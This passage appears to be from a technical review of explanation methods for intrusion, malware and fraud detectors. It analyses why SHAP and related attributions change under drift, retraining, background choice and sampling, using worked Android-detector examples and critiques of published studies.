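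The methods disagreed considerably about which features matter. Every top-ranked SHAP feature also appeared in VoTE-XAI's explanations, but some features in those explanations were not top-ranked by SHAP. The time-to-live value of packets from the destination appeared in 83% to 99% of the minimal sets for several attacks and had an average SHAP value of zero for most of them. Both results can be correct, so the zero values don't show that SHAP is unfaithful to the model. For example, a detector might flag every flow with a high packet rate unless its time to live is 0, a value that never occurs in the background data. Learning the time to live never changes the expected output, so its SHAP value is zero. VoTE-XAI has to guarantee the prediction for every possible value, including 0, so every minimal set for a flagged flow must include the feature. SHAP describes what matters among the inputs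 in the background data, while VoTE-XAI covers every input that is logically possible. This wider coverage is useful because attackers might well send unusual inputs, but a feature can also appear in nearly all of VoTE-XAI's explanations because of inputs that nobody will ever send.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani support VoTE-XAI's semantic correctness by pointing out that it often selected the timing of the TCP handshake, the exchange that opens TCP connections. Security researchers recognise this timing as an indicator of certain floods and scans, but SHAP gave it almost no weight. However, the same feature was also frequent in explanations of UDP and ICMP floods, which involve no handshake. In those cases it can only have shown that a handshake was missing, which may be sensible for a detector to use but is not the indicator described in the literature.

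Agreement between the methods does not guarantee that their explanations make sense either. Both rank a feature called Seq at or near the top for almost every attack on the dataset with 92 features. The dataset's description defines Seq as a sequence number for flows. If it simply counts flows in the order of recording, it indicates when in the experiment a flow occurred, and the detector could use this to recognize attacks because experimenters usually launch them in blocks. Both explanations would then be faithful to the model but point to a shortcut feature. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that a logically sound explanation is sound with respect to the model, and that its value as security evidence depends on how good the model is.

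A more direct approach is to write down in advance which features an explanation should contain. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (Alquliti, Karafili and Kang, 2025) does this for CICIDS2017, a standard intrusion dataset. It links each type of attack to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, links these to detection methods in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, and derives a reference set of features for each attack. Feature Alignment Precision (FAP) is the share of an explanation's top $k$ features that belong to the reference set. Feature Alignment Recall (FAR) is the share of the reference set that appears in the top $k$. If two of the top five features belong to a reference set of ten, FAP is 0.4 and FAR is 0.2. A third score, FAF1, is their harmonic mean, here 0.27.

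One study used a random forest, a deep neural network, and a hybrid network with convolutional and recurrent layers. It computed SHAP values for the attacks each model classified correctly and measured FAP.

| Top features counted | Random forest | Deep neural network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

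Alquliti and colleagues conclude that the explanations of the two neural networks match domain knowledge better than the forest's. They report no random-feature control, but the precision values in their table can be used for a rough check. A random ranking has the same expected precision at every cutoff, while a ranking that puts the features expected from domain knowledge first has high precision that falls as the cutoff increases. Precision falls for the deep neural network, so its ranking contains some of the expected structure. For the forest and the hybrid network, precision is flat or rises slightly, as it might in a random ranking.

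Even a valid low score could mean that SHAP misdescribed the model, that the model relies on shortcut features, or that the reference set is incomplete. For two types of attack, infiltration and bots, the reference sets were empty, so FAR was zero whatever the explanation contained. Alquliti and colleagues accept that the sets need refinement and suggest using feedback from users. Under drift, this refinement has to be continual, because a complete list becomes incomplete as attackers' methods change. For example, a reference set for Android malware from the years of text-message fraud would count SEND_SMS as correct and the accessibility permission as a mistake.

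## Why attributions change

If a detector's explanations in June differ from those in January, there are at least five possible causes. The detector may have received different inputs, the developer may have retrained it, or someone may have replaced the explainer's background data. An estimator such as KernelSHAP may have drawn a different random sample. The explainer may also have queried the model on feature combinations that do not occur in the data, where the model's output is partly arbitrary. A single drift score mixes all five causes, although an analyst should respond to them differently, for example by reading a retrained model's new explanations closely but ignoring sampling noise.

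### The SHAP value of a linear model

A linear model is simple enough to show most of these causes separately. Its output is $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $b$ is a constant. If only the features in $S$ are known and the others take their background averages, the expected output is

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i]$$

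Adding feature $j$ to $S$ replaces $w_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$ with $w_j x_j$ and leaves every other term alone. The output therefore changes by $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, whatever else is in $S$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, and they are all equal, so

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$$

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proves this formula for independent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that interventional SHAP gives the same result for correlated features, because it fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones.

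Take an invented Android detector with two features. The first is whether an app loads extra code while it runs, with a weight of 2, and the second is whether it can send text messages, with a weight of 1. The constant is zero, and the detector raises an alarm if the score reaches 2.5, which happens only if an app has both features. In a background of older apps, 10% load extra code and 50% can send text messages. An app with both features scores 3, and its attributions are

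$$\phi_{\text{code}} = 2\,(1 - 0.1) = 1.8, \qquad \phi_{\text{text}} = 1\,(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$$

They add up to 2.3, the difference between this app's score and the background average of 0.7.

### Different inputs, same model

Suppose that 10% of the apps reaching the detector in one month load extra code, and that 80% do so in a later month. The model and the background stay the same. An app that loads code gets an attribution of 1.8 for that feature, and an app that does not gets 2 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.2. The average absolute attribution is 0.36 in the first month and 1.48 in the second. The attribution for text messages is either 0.5 or −0.5, so its average absolute value is 0.5 in any month. Text messages rank first in the earlier month and code loading ranks first in the later one because the mix of apps has changed, although any given app would get the same explanation in both months.

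By contrast, the signed average of $\phi_j$ over a month is $w_j$ times the difference between that month's average of the feature and the background average. If each month's own data serve as its background, this difference is zero for every feature. Sengupta and colleagues' ERI-D score, which compares average explanations before and after a shift, would then equal 1 for any linear detector, no matter how much the malware had changed.

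Attributions can also change while the distribution of the model's outputs stays the same. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that adds two features, one uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the features swap ranges, the sum has the same distribution as before, but against the original background the first feature's average attribution rises from 0 to 1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1. A team that monitored only the detector's scores would miss this shift.

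In another of their experiments, even the distribution of each feature stayed the same. They trained boosted trees to predict the product of two independent features, then raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, a statistical test found no difference in either feature alone (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but it did find one in the SHAP values (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁷). For an exact product of features that average zero, each feature's SHAP value is half of $x_1 x_2$, so raising the correlation raises its average from 0 to 0.1. A p-value this small mostly reflects the sample size and does not show that an analyst would notice the change.

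### A different background

Now someone replaces the background of older apps with recent ones, of which 80% load extra code and 10% can send text messages. The attributions of the same app under the same model become

$$\phi_{\text{code}} = 2\,(1 - 0.8) = 0.4, \qquad \phi_{\text{text}} = 1\,(1 - 0.1) = 0.9$$

The ranking of code loading and text messaging flips when the background data changes. Both explanations are correct, because each shows what sets this app apart from the apps in its background. Code loading ranks higher against the older background because it was unusual a few years ago, and text messaging ranks higher against the recent one because it is unusual in current apps.

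The right background depends on the reader's purpose. A developer checking what a model learned can reasonably compare alerts with the training data. An analyst who wants to know why an alert stands out today needs recent data, but recent data can contain the attack. If someone draws the background from live traffic during a flood, most rows are flood packets, and the features that identify the flood get attributions near zero. A background of recent traffic that analysts have confirmed as benign avoids this but requires more labelling. Haug and colleagues raise a related difficulty for data streams, where the baseline should represent missing information but what counts as missing can change over time.

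Integrated Gradients can change with the baseline even when the model has no fault. *TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) computes them twice for the same image and network, once with an all-zero image as the baseline and once with a blurred copy. It calls the Euclidean distance between the results the Attribution Drift Score and treats a high score as a sign of brittle reasoning. Scores ranged from 0.42 to 10.95 across five networks and three image datasets. This interpretation is doubtful because, for a linear model, Integrated Gradients equal $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'$ is the baseline, so the score depends only on the weights and on how far apart the two baselines are. The Android detector is not brittle, yet it scores 1.46 when the two sets of background means are used as baselines, because each set of attributions is measured from a different starting point.

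### Retraining and equally accurate models

Next, the developer retrains the detector, and the weights change from (2, 1) to (1, 2). Against the older background, the attributions are

$$\phi_{\text{code}} = 1\,(1 - 0.1) = 0.9, \qquad \phi_{\text{text}} = 2\,(1 - 0.5) = 1.0$$

Text messages now rank first, but the app still scores 3. Both versions of the detector raise an alarm only for apps with both features, so they label every possible app the same way, and no accuracy test can tell them apart.

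*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where comparably accurate models make the same decision about an input, but the features associated with that decision differ. The paper warns that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. For example, both versions of the Android detector apply the same rule, and their attributions differ only because SHAP explains the score and not the alarm.

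Haug and colleagues show that if retraining changes the output for an input, the base value or at least one attribution must also change, because the base value and the attributions add up to the output. Attributions can also change when the output stays the same, as in the example app, which kept its score of 3.

Redundant features are a common reason why equally accurate detectors differ in practice. If every app in the training data has either both of two features or neither, a linear model gives those apps the same scores however it splits a fixed total weight between the two. The training algorithm or the random seed then determines the split. Chen and colleagues note that Lasso, a linear method that pushes most weights to zero, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group, whereas Elastic Net spreads weight across the group. A Lasso detector is therefore more likely to swap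 one feature for another when the developer retrains it.

Such a swap can affect whether a detector catches new malware once the data shift. Suppose the alarm threshold is 1.5 and new malware still loads extra code but no longer sends text messages. The detector with weights (2, 1) scores it 2 and catches it, while the one with weights (1, 2) scores it 1 and misses it. On training data in which the two features always occurred together, the detectors were equally accurate and only their explanations differed. A developer who saw that difference could have tested both detectors on apps with only one of the features.

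*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) found this kind of variation between random seeds. On the UDBLag dataset, the top three features of decision trees differed between two seeds, whether the ranking came from the trees' built-in importance, from permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature) or from SHAP. On a dataset of 5G traffic, the top two features were Seq and the source's time to live across seeds, for both decision trees and a linear classifier. This stability may not be a good sign, because every training run will find a strong shortcut. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's 5G explanations also ranked a feature named Seq highly, and that feature may be a shortcut.

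A developer may also replace one type of model with another during an update. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models of different types that make the same predictions, which separates the effect of model type from variation between seeds and from disagreement between explanation methods applied to a single model. It identifies the type of model as the source of the disagreement. Checking that the old and new detectors give the same labels therefore does not guarantee that their explanations match. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) makes a similar point about genetic data, where the level of disagreement between models' predictions is a poor guide to the level of disagreement between their explanations.

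Averaging several models can reduce the variation in attributions. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that explanations of such ensembles agree more closely than explanations of single models, and warns that without them, periodic retraining can make explanations less consistent. For the Android detector, averaging the two versions gives weights of (1.5, 1.5) and attributions of 1.35 and 0.75, halfway between those of the two versions. The average explanation is more repeatable, but it describes the ensemble, so it is faithful only if the ensemble raises the alarms.

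### Correlated features

The attributions so far were interventional, so they ignored any relation between the two features, which conditional SHAP takes into account. Suppose every older app that loads extra code can also send text messages. Learning that an app loads code then raises its expected score to 3, because the text-message feature is certain to be present too. In the table, the shares stay at 10% and 50%, and only how often the features occur together changes. Each cell gives the attribution of code loading, then that of text messages.

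| Code-loading apps that can send texts | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.80, 0.50 | 1.95, 0.35 |
| 50% (features independent) | 1.80, 0.50 | 1.80, 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.80, 0.50 | 1.68, 0.62 |

A shift in correlation therefore changes conditional attributions even if the model, the app and both averages stay the same. Interventional attributions of a linear model do not change in this case. Mougan and colleagues claim that SHAP values detect a change in correlation. For linear models, this holds only if SHAP is computed with a version that accounts for correlation, as theirs does.

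Conditional SHAP can also credit a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional attribution was zero, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with features in the model. Suppose a malware detector uses only code loading, with a weight of 2, and a certain library version appears in exactly the 10% of apps that load code. For an app with both, conditional SHAP gives 0.9 to code loading and 0.9 to the library version. If the library version later becomes unrelated to code loading, the attributions become 1.8 and 0. An analyst who saw the library version disappear from the explanation might conclude that the model had stopped using it, although the model never used it.

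Chen and colleagues argue that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP is right in general. They call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and they compared the two on two tasks, one suited to each. In the first task, they took a model that predicted loan defaults and replaced up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features with average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, because that ranking contained only features that the model used. In the second task, they simulated drug responses that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and ranked the genes by their attributions in a Lasso model. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because conditional SHAP also gives credit to genes that the model left out but that are correlated with genes it used.

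On this argument, a developer auditing a detector should use interventional SHAP. The case for conditional SHAP is that an analyst wants to understand the attack more than the model. That case is weaker in security than in genetics, because correlations between security features often come from an attacker's toolkit, a software release or the program that recorded the traffic, and any of these can change within weeks. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also shows that the reason for a correlation matters. In a linear model with two features that share a hidden common cause, attributions that follow the causal structure equal the interventional ones. A toolkit that adds both code loading and text messaging to an app is one such cause.

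Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute after a shift. It needs the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, and Aas and colleagues point out that this is rarely available. An estimate from last year's apps relies on correlations that may have changed since. For a new malware family with an unusual combination of features, there may be no similar apps to estimate the distribution from.

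### Queries outside the data

Interventional SHAP avoids that estimation problem but evaluates the model on inputs that may not exist. For example, two detectors might use two related features, whether an app requests the text-message permission and whether its code uses it. The first detector gives an app a score of 3 if its code uses the permission, and the second does so only if the app also requests it. In this data, no app uses the permission without requesting it, so each app gets the same score from both detectors.

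Suppose half of the background apps have both features, the other half have neither, and the app being explained has both. For the first detector, interventional SHAP gives 0 to the request and 1.5 to the use. For the second, it gives 0.75 to each. The difference comes entirely from apps that use the permission without requesting it, which the first detector scores 3 and the second scores 0. Conditional SHAP never evaluates that combination and gives 0.75 to each feature for both detectors.

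Both interventional explanations are correct, because the two detectors treat the impossible app differently. Training data cannot determine how a model treats inputs that never occur. Retraining can therefore change how the model treats them, and so change the attributions, without changing any real alert.

Distribution shift tends to produce more of these queries. When the input and the background come from different periods or networks, each query mixes values from both. For example, a flow from a network with many file transfers might have an average packet size of 1,200 bytes, while flows in the old background have a maximum of 90 bytes. A query that combines this average with this maximum describes an impossible flow. Such contradictions are usually rarer and smaller when all the data come from one network. Linear models are unaffected because the formula above holds for any combination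 of values. But the trees and neural networks in most detectors can respond to such flows in untested ways.

### Sampling error

KernelSHAP samples both background rows and on/off patterns, and each sample adds noise. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured the noise from the background rows. They trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and explained it with a different SHAP estimator that also needs a background. They then redrew only the background, 100 times for each size from 100 to 1,000 rows. The variance of the SHAP values for age, summed over all the explained cases, fell from 153 with 100 rows, the size suggested in the SHAP software's documentation, to 11 with 1,000 rows.

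Rankings also varied between draws. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into four equal groups and measured how similar each group was from one draw to another. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.87 with 100 rows and 0.92 with 1,000. It was lowest for the second group, just below the most important features. Features in the middle of a ranking probably have similar importance values, so a small error can swap them.

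The Android example supports this explanation. The retrained detector's two attributions, 0.9 and 1.0, are close. If the two features are independent, sampling error would reverse their order in about one in six random draws of 100 background rows, and in about one in 800 draws of 1,000 rows. The original attributions, 1.8 and 0.5, are so far apart that 100 rows are plenty to order them correctly.

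The choice of patterns is the other source of noise. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) groups the patterns into layers. Layer 1 contains the patterns with one feature on or one feature off, layer 2 those with two on or two off, and so on. For 15 features and a budget of 1,200 patterns, KernelSHAP uses all 30 patterns in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2, then draws the remaining 960 at random from more than 32,000 others. On a dried-bean dataset with a budget of 200, three identical runs on the same input selected different sets of four features. Over 20 runs, the Jaccard similarity was 0.74.

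These budgets look very small for malware data. For LAMDA's 4,561 features, layer 1 has 9,122 patterns and layer 2 has about 20.8 million. With fewer patterns than features, the regression has no unique solution. A user can add a penalty that sets many attributions to zero, but a zero may then only mean that the penalty removed the feature. Having more features also makes chance findings more likely. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 4,561 errors would typically be nearly four standard deviations from zero, compared with about two for 15 features. A top-ten list could then include features that don't affect the classifier's output.

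Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that the error consists almost entirely of random variation between runs, with negligible bias, and that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of patterns. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many patterns. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below a set share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If it is still 10% of that gap after 2,000 patterns, reaching 1% will take about 200,000 in total. Pairing each pattern with its opposite, with on and off features swapped, reduced the number needed by a factor of nine on average across four datasets, none of them from security.

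Kelodjou and colleagues remove the randomness instead. Their method completes each layer before starting the next, so repeated runs agree exactly if the budget covers only whole layers. This guarantees repeatability but not accuracy, and they describe the version that stops after layer 1 as an attribution method in itself. Similarly, fixing the random seed makes two runs identical, but both can be equally far from the true Shapley values.

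A baseline with few active features can reduce the problem. If the only background row is an app with no features, any feature absent from the explained app has an attribution of exactly zero, because it can never change the output. The explainer then has to consider only the strings in the app, not the whole vocabulary. However, every attribution is then relative to an empty app, which is not a realistic point of comparison. For tree-based detectors, TreeSHAP does not need to sample patterns at all.

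### Changing one thing at a time

Changing one component at a time can separate the causes. Rerunning the explainer with only new random patterns measures the noise floor. Drawing another background from the same period adds the noise from background sampling. Explaining the same alerts with a background from a later period shows the effect of the new comparison group. Explaining later alerts with the original model and background shows the effect of the inputs. Impossible queries can be measured by counting how many of the explainer's queries break a known rule, such as the rule that average packet size cannot exceed the maximum.

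If the developer retrains on new data and the explanations change, part of the change may be due to the random seed. As a control, the developer can retrain several times on the old data with different seeds to estimate how large that part is. Matching the seeds does not remove the problem. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detectors that analyse records of how programs and files interact, notes that two runs with the same recorded seed may still have received different features. Some of its experiments therefore use the same prepared inputs and initial model state for both runs in a pair.

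TreeSHAP can mix the effects of a changed model and a changed background without warning. By default, it takes its background from the sample counts in the trees, so retraining on new data changes both at once. The interventional version separates the two effects if both models use the same explicit reference data. The separate ERI scores of Sengupta and colleagues also vary one factor at a time, but their optional overall score combines the causes again.

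Even a careful comparison may not divide the total change neatly. The table shows the Android app's attributions under both sets of weights and both backgrounds, again with code loading first.

| Weights | Older background | Recent background |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2, 1) | 1.8, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.9 |
| Retrained (1, 2) | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.2, 1.8 |

An update that changes both the model and the background data lowers the attribution for code loading from 1.8 to 0.2, a fall of 1.6. If the background changes first, it accounts for 1.4 of the fall and retraining for 0.2. If retraining comes first, it accounts for 0.9 and the background for 0.7. The order matters because the formula multiplies the weight by the distance from the background mean. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley formula does for features, assigns 1.05 to the background and 0.55 to retraining. Reporting the attributions for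 all four combinations of model and background takes little more space and lets readers see how the effect of each change depends on the other.

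## Malware and fraud detectors followed over time

We could change the invented Android detector's inputs, weights or background data while keeping everything else fixed. Studies that follow real detectors over several years can rarely do this, because new apps arrive, developers retrain the models, and researchers often draw fresh background data for each period. A reported drift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these stayed fixed.

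### Eighteen features out of a hundred

For each month from June 2013 to January 2025, Haque and colleagues used KernelSHAP with 100 background apps to compute explanations for 100 of LAMDA's Android apps, then listed the 100 highest-ranked features. They measured the Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard similarity) between each month's list and the next. The distance stayed high, close to 0.9, except for a sharp drop around September 2017, which they interpreted as either a rare stable period or an anomaly.

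Two lists of 100 features that share $x$ of them contain $200 - x$ different features in total, so a distance of 0.9 means

$$\frac{x}{200-x} = 0.1, \qquad x \approx 18$$

About 82 of the 100 features therefore dropped out of the list from one month to the next. Two random lists of 100 from LAMDA's 4,561 features would share about two (100 × 100 / 4,561), a distance of 0.99. The real lists share about 18, roughly eight times as many, so part of the list does persist between months.

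The comparison with chance probably overstates the agreement between months a little. KernelSHAP gives a feature zero attribution if it has the same value in the explained app and every background app, and many LAMDA features are rare. A stricter filter that keeps roughly the features found in more than 1% of apps leaves only about 900. A feature found in 0.1% of apps has an 82% chance of being absent from all 200 apps used in a month. If only 1,500 features could receive an attribution in both months, two random lists would share about seven features, and an overlap of 18 would be less than three times chance.

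On API Graph, the older Android collection, the distance between consecutive months fell gradually from 2013 to 2018, and Haque and colleagues conclude that explanations were more stable there. When they repeated the analysis with the top 1,000 features, API Graph's distances were mostly below 0.3, while LAMDA's were moderate to high, with frequent spikes. This contrast is harder to interpret with longer lists, because their chance overlap depends heavily on how many features the dataset has. Two random lists of 1,000 features would have a distance of 0.88 in LAMDA. In a dataset with only 1,200 features, they would share about 833 and have a distance of 0.29. Some of the difference between API Graph and LAMDA could therefore come from their different numbers of features.

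Haque and colleagues also compared the order of the features, but they describe the measure's direction inconsistently. They call it a Kendall distance and write that low distances suggest consistent reasoning, but then take low values as a sign of drift, which would be right for a correlation. For LAMDA they report moderate, steady values. A normalised Kendall distance between unrelated rankings is 0.5, so "moderate" might mean partial agreement or none. With 18 features in common, two lists also have only 153 pairs whose order can be compared.

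### How much of the turnover could be noise

A distance of 0.9 could arise without any drift. Suppose the same 100 features mattered most in every month, but each month's estimated list included only 42 of them, plus 58 others chosen at random. Two lists would then share about 18 features, as in LAMDA.

Errors of that size are plausible. Of LAMDA's 369,906 malicious apps, 150,604 belong to families that appear only once, so even two samples of 100 apps from the same month would contain rather different malware. KernelSHAP adds its own sampling error, which can be large with thousands of features. AL-Essa and colleagues thought this sampling might explain part of the instability they measured on memory and network data, according to Alharbi and Syed (2026) in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*.

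Haque and colleagues ran each month five times but report only comparisons between months. If each run drew new apps and new patterns, comparing the five lists from one month would have shown how much they differ by chance. Comparing months further apart would also help. If real change drives the turnover, January should share far fewer features with December than with February, whereas an overlap of about 18 for both pairs would mean that most of the turnover is noise. The detectors still worked well on the held-out final months of 2013 and 2014, which points somewhat towards noise. Such performance would be hard to reconcile with losing four fifths of the features that matter every month, though redundant features could make it possible.

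The mix of apps changed as well. Malware made up 51% of LAMDA's apps in 2013, 1.6% in 2024 and 0.05% in 2025, when the dataset contains only 23 malicious apps. Unless Haque and colleagues balanced their monthly samples, the explanations for the last year or so describe almost nothing but benign software. They report spikes in the top-1,000 distances in early 2017, in 2018 and in early 2024. The share of malware fell from 41% to 22% between 2016 and 2017, rose to 38% in 2018, and fell from 15% to 1.6% between 2023 and 2024. Part of each spike may therefore reflect how much malware the researchers could collect. (The largest change in percentage points, from 48% in 2022 to 15% in 2023, is not among the spikes they list, so the mix cannot be the whole explanation.)

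An appendix identifies the explained model as a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. Haque and colleagues do not say whether they trained it once or retrained it over the months. They write that the explanations changed "despite stable classification performance". Stable performance would fit regular retraining, since the detectors they trained only on 2013 and 2014 data did badly on later apps. They used 100 background apps per month, which suggests that the background changed too. The data certainly changed, because the distributions of individual features diverged more as the gap between years grew. It is unknown how much of the explanation drift came from the apps, the background, the model or the sampling.

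### A fixed detector on later payments

Ozechi's fraud study removes several of these ambiguities by keeping the detector fixed. The detector is an Isolation Forest, a set of trees that split the training data at random thresholds on random features. An unusual payment tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. Training uses no fraud labels.

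Ozechi explained its scores with ExIFFI, which follows a payment down each tree. At every split, ExIFFI gives the chosen feature points equal to the number of training samples before the split divided by the number that went the same way as the payment. For example, the feature gets 100 points if the split takes the payment from a group of 1,000 samples into a group of 10, but only 2 points if the new group has 500. ExIFFI adds up these points over all trees and scales them to sum to one. It uses no separate background data and, once the forest is built, no random sampling, so repeated explanations of the same payment are identical.

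Ozechi trained the forest on the earliest 60% of the IEEE-CIS payments and applied it unchanged to four later windows of 59,054 payments each. As a second test for concept drift, Ozechi trained a supervised fraud classifier on that first period and found no significant loss of performance in any window. Like the test described earlier, this one cannot rule out a modest change in P(Y|X).

The covariate shift affected many features but was mostly small. With this many payments, a gap of about 0.006 between two cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level before any correction, which helps explain why more than half the features differed significantly. The largest gap for any feature was 0.157 to 0.225, depending on the window. The median Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.0003 and 0.0007, where zero means identical distributions and completely separate ones score at least 0.69.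 The results therefore apply more to mild drift than to a sudden change in how fraudsters operate.

Under these conditions the explanations stayed fairly similar, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between adjacent windows. The top five features' share of attribution fell from 0.18 to 0.17, so attribution spread slightly more widely over the 376 features. Ozechi tested fidelity separately from stability by replacing each payment's top five features with their medians from the training period and measuring the relative change in the anomaly score. This changed the score far more than replacing randomly chosen features did. Replacing the top-ranked feature alone changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, and replacing the top 20 changed it 12.2 times as much as replacing 20 random ones.

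The table gives the average change in score, in per cent, after replacing the top five features. Ozechi also trained four other forests, each on a single later window, and applied each forest to all four windows.

| Training data | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Change, window 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60% | 3.49 | 3.37 | 3.27 | 3.17 | −9.1% |
| Window 1 | 3.28 | 3.08 | 3.06 | 2.93 | −10.7% |
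| Window 2 | 3.35 | 2.90 | 3.08 | 3.04 | −9.2% |
| Window 3 | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.95 | 3.03 | −3.5% |
| Window 4 | 3.06 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.89 | −5.6% |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with Ozechi's conclusion that data drift reduces explanation fidelity. The last forest was trained on window 4, yet its fidelity is lowest there and highest in window 1. The forest trained on window 2 also has its lowest fidelity on its own window. If moving away from the training data reduced fidelity, both forests should have their highest fidelity on the windows they were trained on. The decline seems to depend on the payments themselves. Something about the later ones makes replacing five values affect every forest less.

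One possible explanation for the lower fidelity is that attribution is spread across more features. If a score depends on more features, any five of them account for less of it, so a test that always replaces five will give lower fidelity even when the explanation describes the forest just as well as before. The original forest's top-five share fell by about 6% in relative terms, the same order of magnitude as the 9.1%, although the 6% is calculated from rounded shares. Repeating the test with enough features to cover a fixed share of the attribution would help distinguish this effect from a decline in the explanation's quality. The tables give no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how precisely the study measured differences of a few tenths of a percentage point.

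Ozechi also argues that teams must monitor fidelity separately because detection metrics do not show when it falls. In this experiment, however, teams would have noticed a problem from the detection metrics alone. The original forest's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and its PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, fell by 46%. Ozechi acknowledges in the discussion that detection and fidelity declined together. A better argument for the fidelity test is that it needs no labels, since confirmed fraud labels often arrive long after the payment.

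### Old explanations on an updated detector

Ozechi then tested whether the original forest's explanations still describe newer forests, each trained on all the data up to a given window. The methods section describes only forests trained on single windows, so the study used two retraining schemes, and their results differ. The single-window forests had lower fidelity than the original forest in every window. The cumulatively trained forests' own explanations became more effective, changing the score by 3.6% in window 1 and 4.07% in window 4.

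The original forest's top five features still mattered to the updated forests. Replacing them changed the updated forests' scores by about 2.7% to 3.0%, which is 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing five random features and 0.72 to 0.77 times the effect of replacing the updated forests' own top five. The latter ratio did not fall over time, and Ozechi describes the loss from using an older explanation as fixed.

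The steadiness of the ratio makes it unclear what causes the loss. The ratio was already 0.75 in window 1, when the updated forest had seen at most one additional window of data. Isolation Forests choose their splits at random, so two forests trained on the same payments will rank features somewhat differently. Testing the old explanations on a second forest, trained on the original data with another seed, would show how much of the loss comes from this randomness. If that control also gave about 0.75, drift would have contributed almost nothing. Without this control, the result supports the practical claim that old and fresh explanations are not interchangeable, but it does not show that changes in the data are the cause.

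These results come from one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method, as Ozechi acknowledges. The detector is also weak, with an F1 of at most 0.30 across all versions. Explanations of a reliable fraud detector might behave differently.

### Retraining on a month's own malware

Researchers can also learn from drift by keeping the apps fixed and changing the detector's training data. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan and colleagues did this to find out why a detector with Drebin features had declined on Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They kept the five largest of 177 malware families and trained a linear SVM on the first six months of data. Like Drebin's classifier, a linear SVM gives each feature one weight.

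For every later month they also trained an oracle model on the same six months plus half of that month's apps. The original model and the oracle then classified the other half. A real detector could not train on future apps, but the gap between the two models shows what the original had failed to learn. Another oracle, given the month's malware but not its benign apps, performed about as well, so changes in benign software had little to do with the decline.

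The gap grew most sharply in months 25, 31 and 52. The oracle's additional detections came from the Airpush family in month 25, and from the Airpush and Dnotua families in months 31 and 52. Dnotua was absent from the first six months. Adding early Dnotua samples to the training data raised detection considerably over the following years, although F1 still dropped in places.

Chow and colleagues explained the Dnotua apps that only the oracle detected, to see what the oracle had learned. They used Gradient×Input, so with linear models any difference between the two explanations of the same app must come from the weights. Only three features mattered for these apps.

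| Feature | Average weight, original | Average weight, oracle | Share of Dnotua apps | Share of benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| googletagmanager.com | 0.69 | 41.65 | 88.60% | 39.21% |
| startService | 0.61 | 33.97 | 87.96% | 6.09% |
| LAUNCHER | 13.31 | 3.61 | 100.00% | 99.44% |

The explanation changed almost completely because the model changed. The new features helped the model catch apps that the old one had missed, but they are poor evidence of malicious behaviour. The web address belongs to a legitimate Google service for managing tracking and advertising code, and it is about as common in malware overall (37%) as in benign apps (39%). The other feature is an ordinary call that starts a background service. Together the two features identify Dnotua quite well, but an analyst learns little from them about what Dnotua does to a phone.

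For Airpush, the average weight of market.android.com rose from 0.96 to 86.40. This address appears in 52% of Airpush apps and in less than 1% of benign ones. (The published table also lists a 110% rise for play.google.com, but the weights beside it, 12.84 and 14.16, amount to a rise of 10%.)

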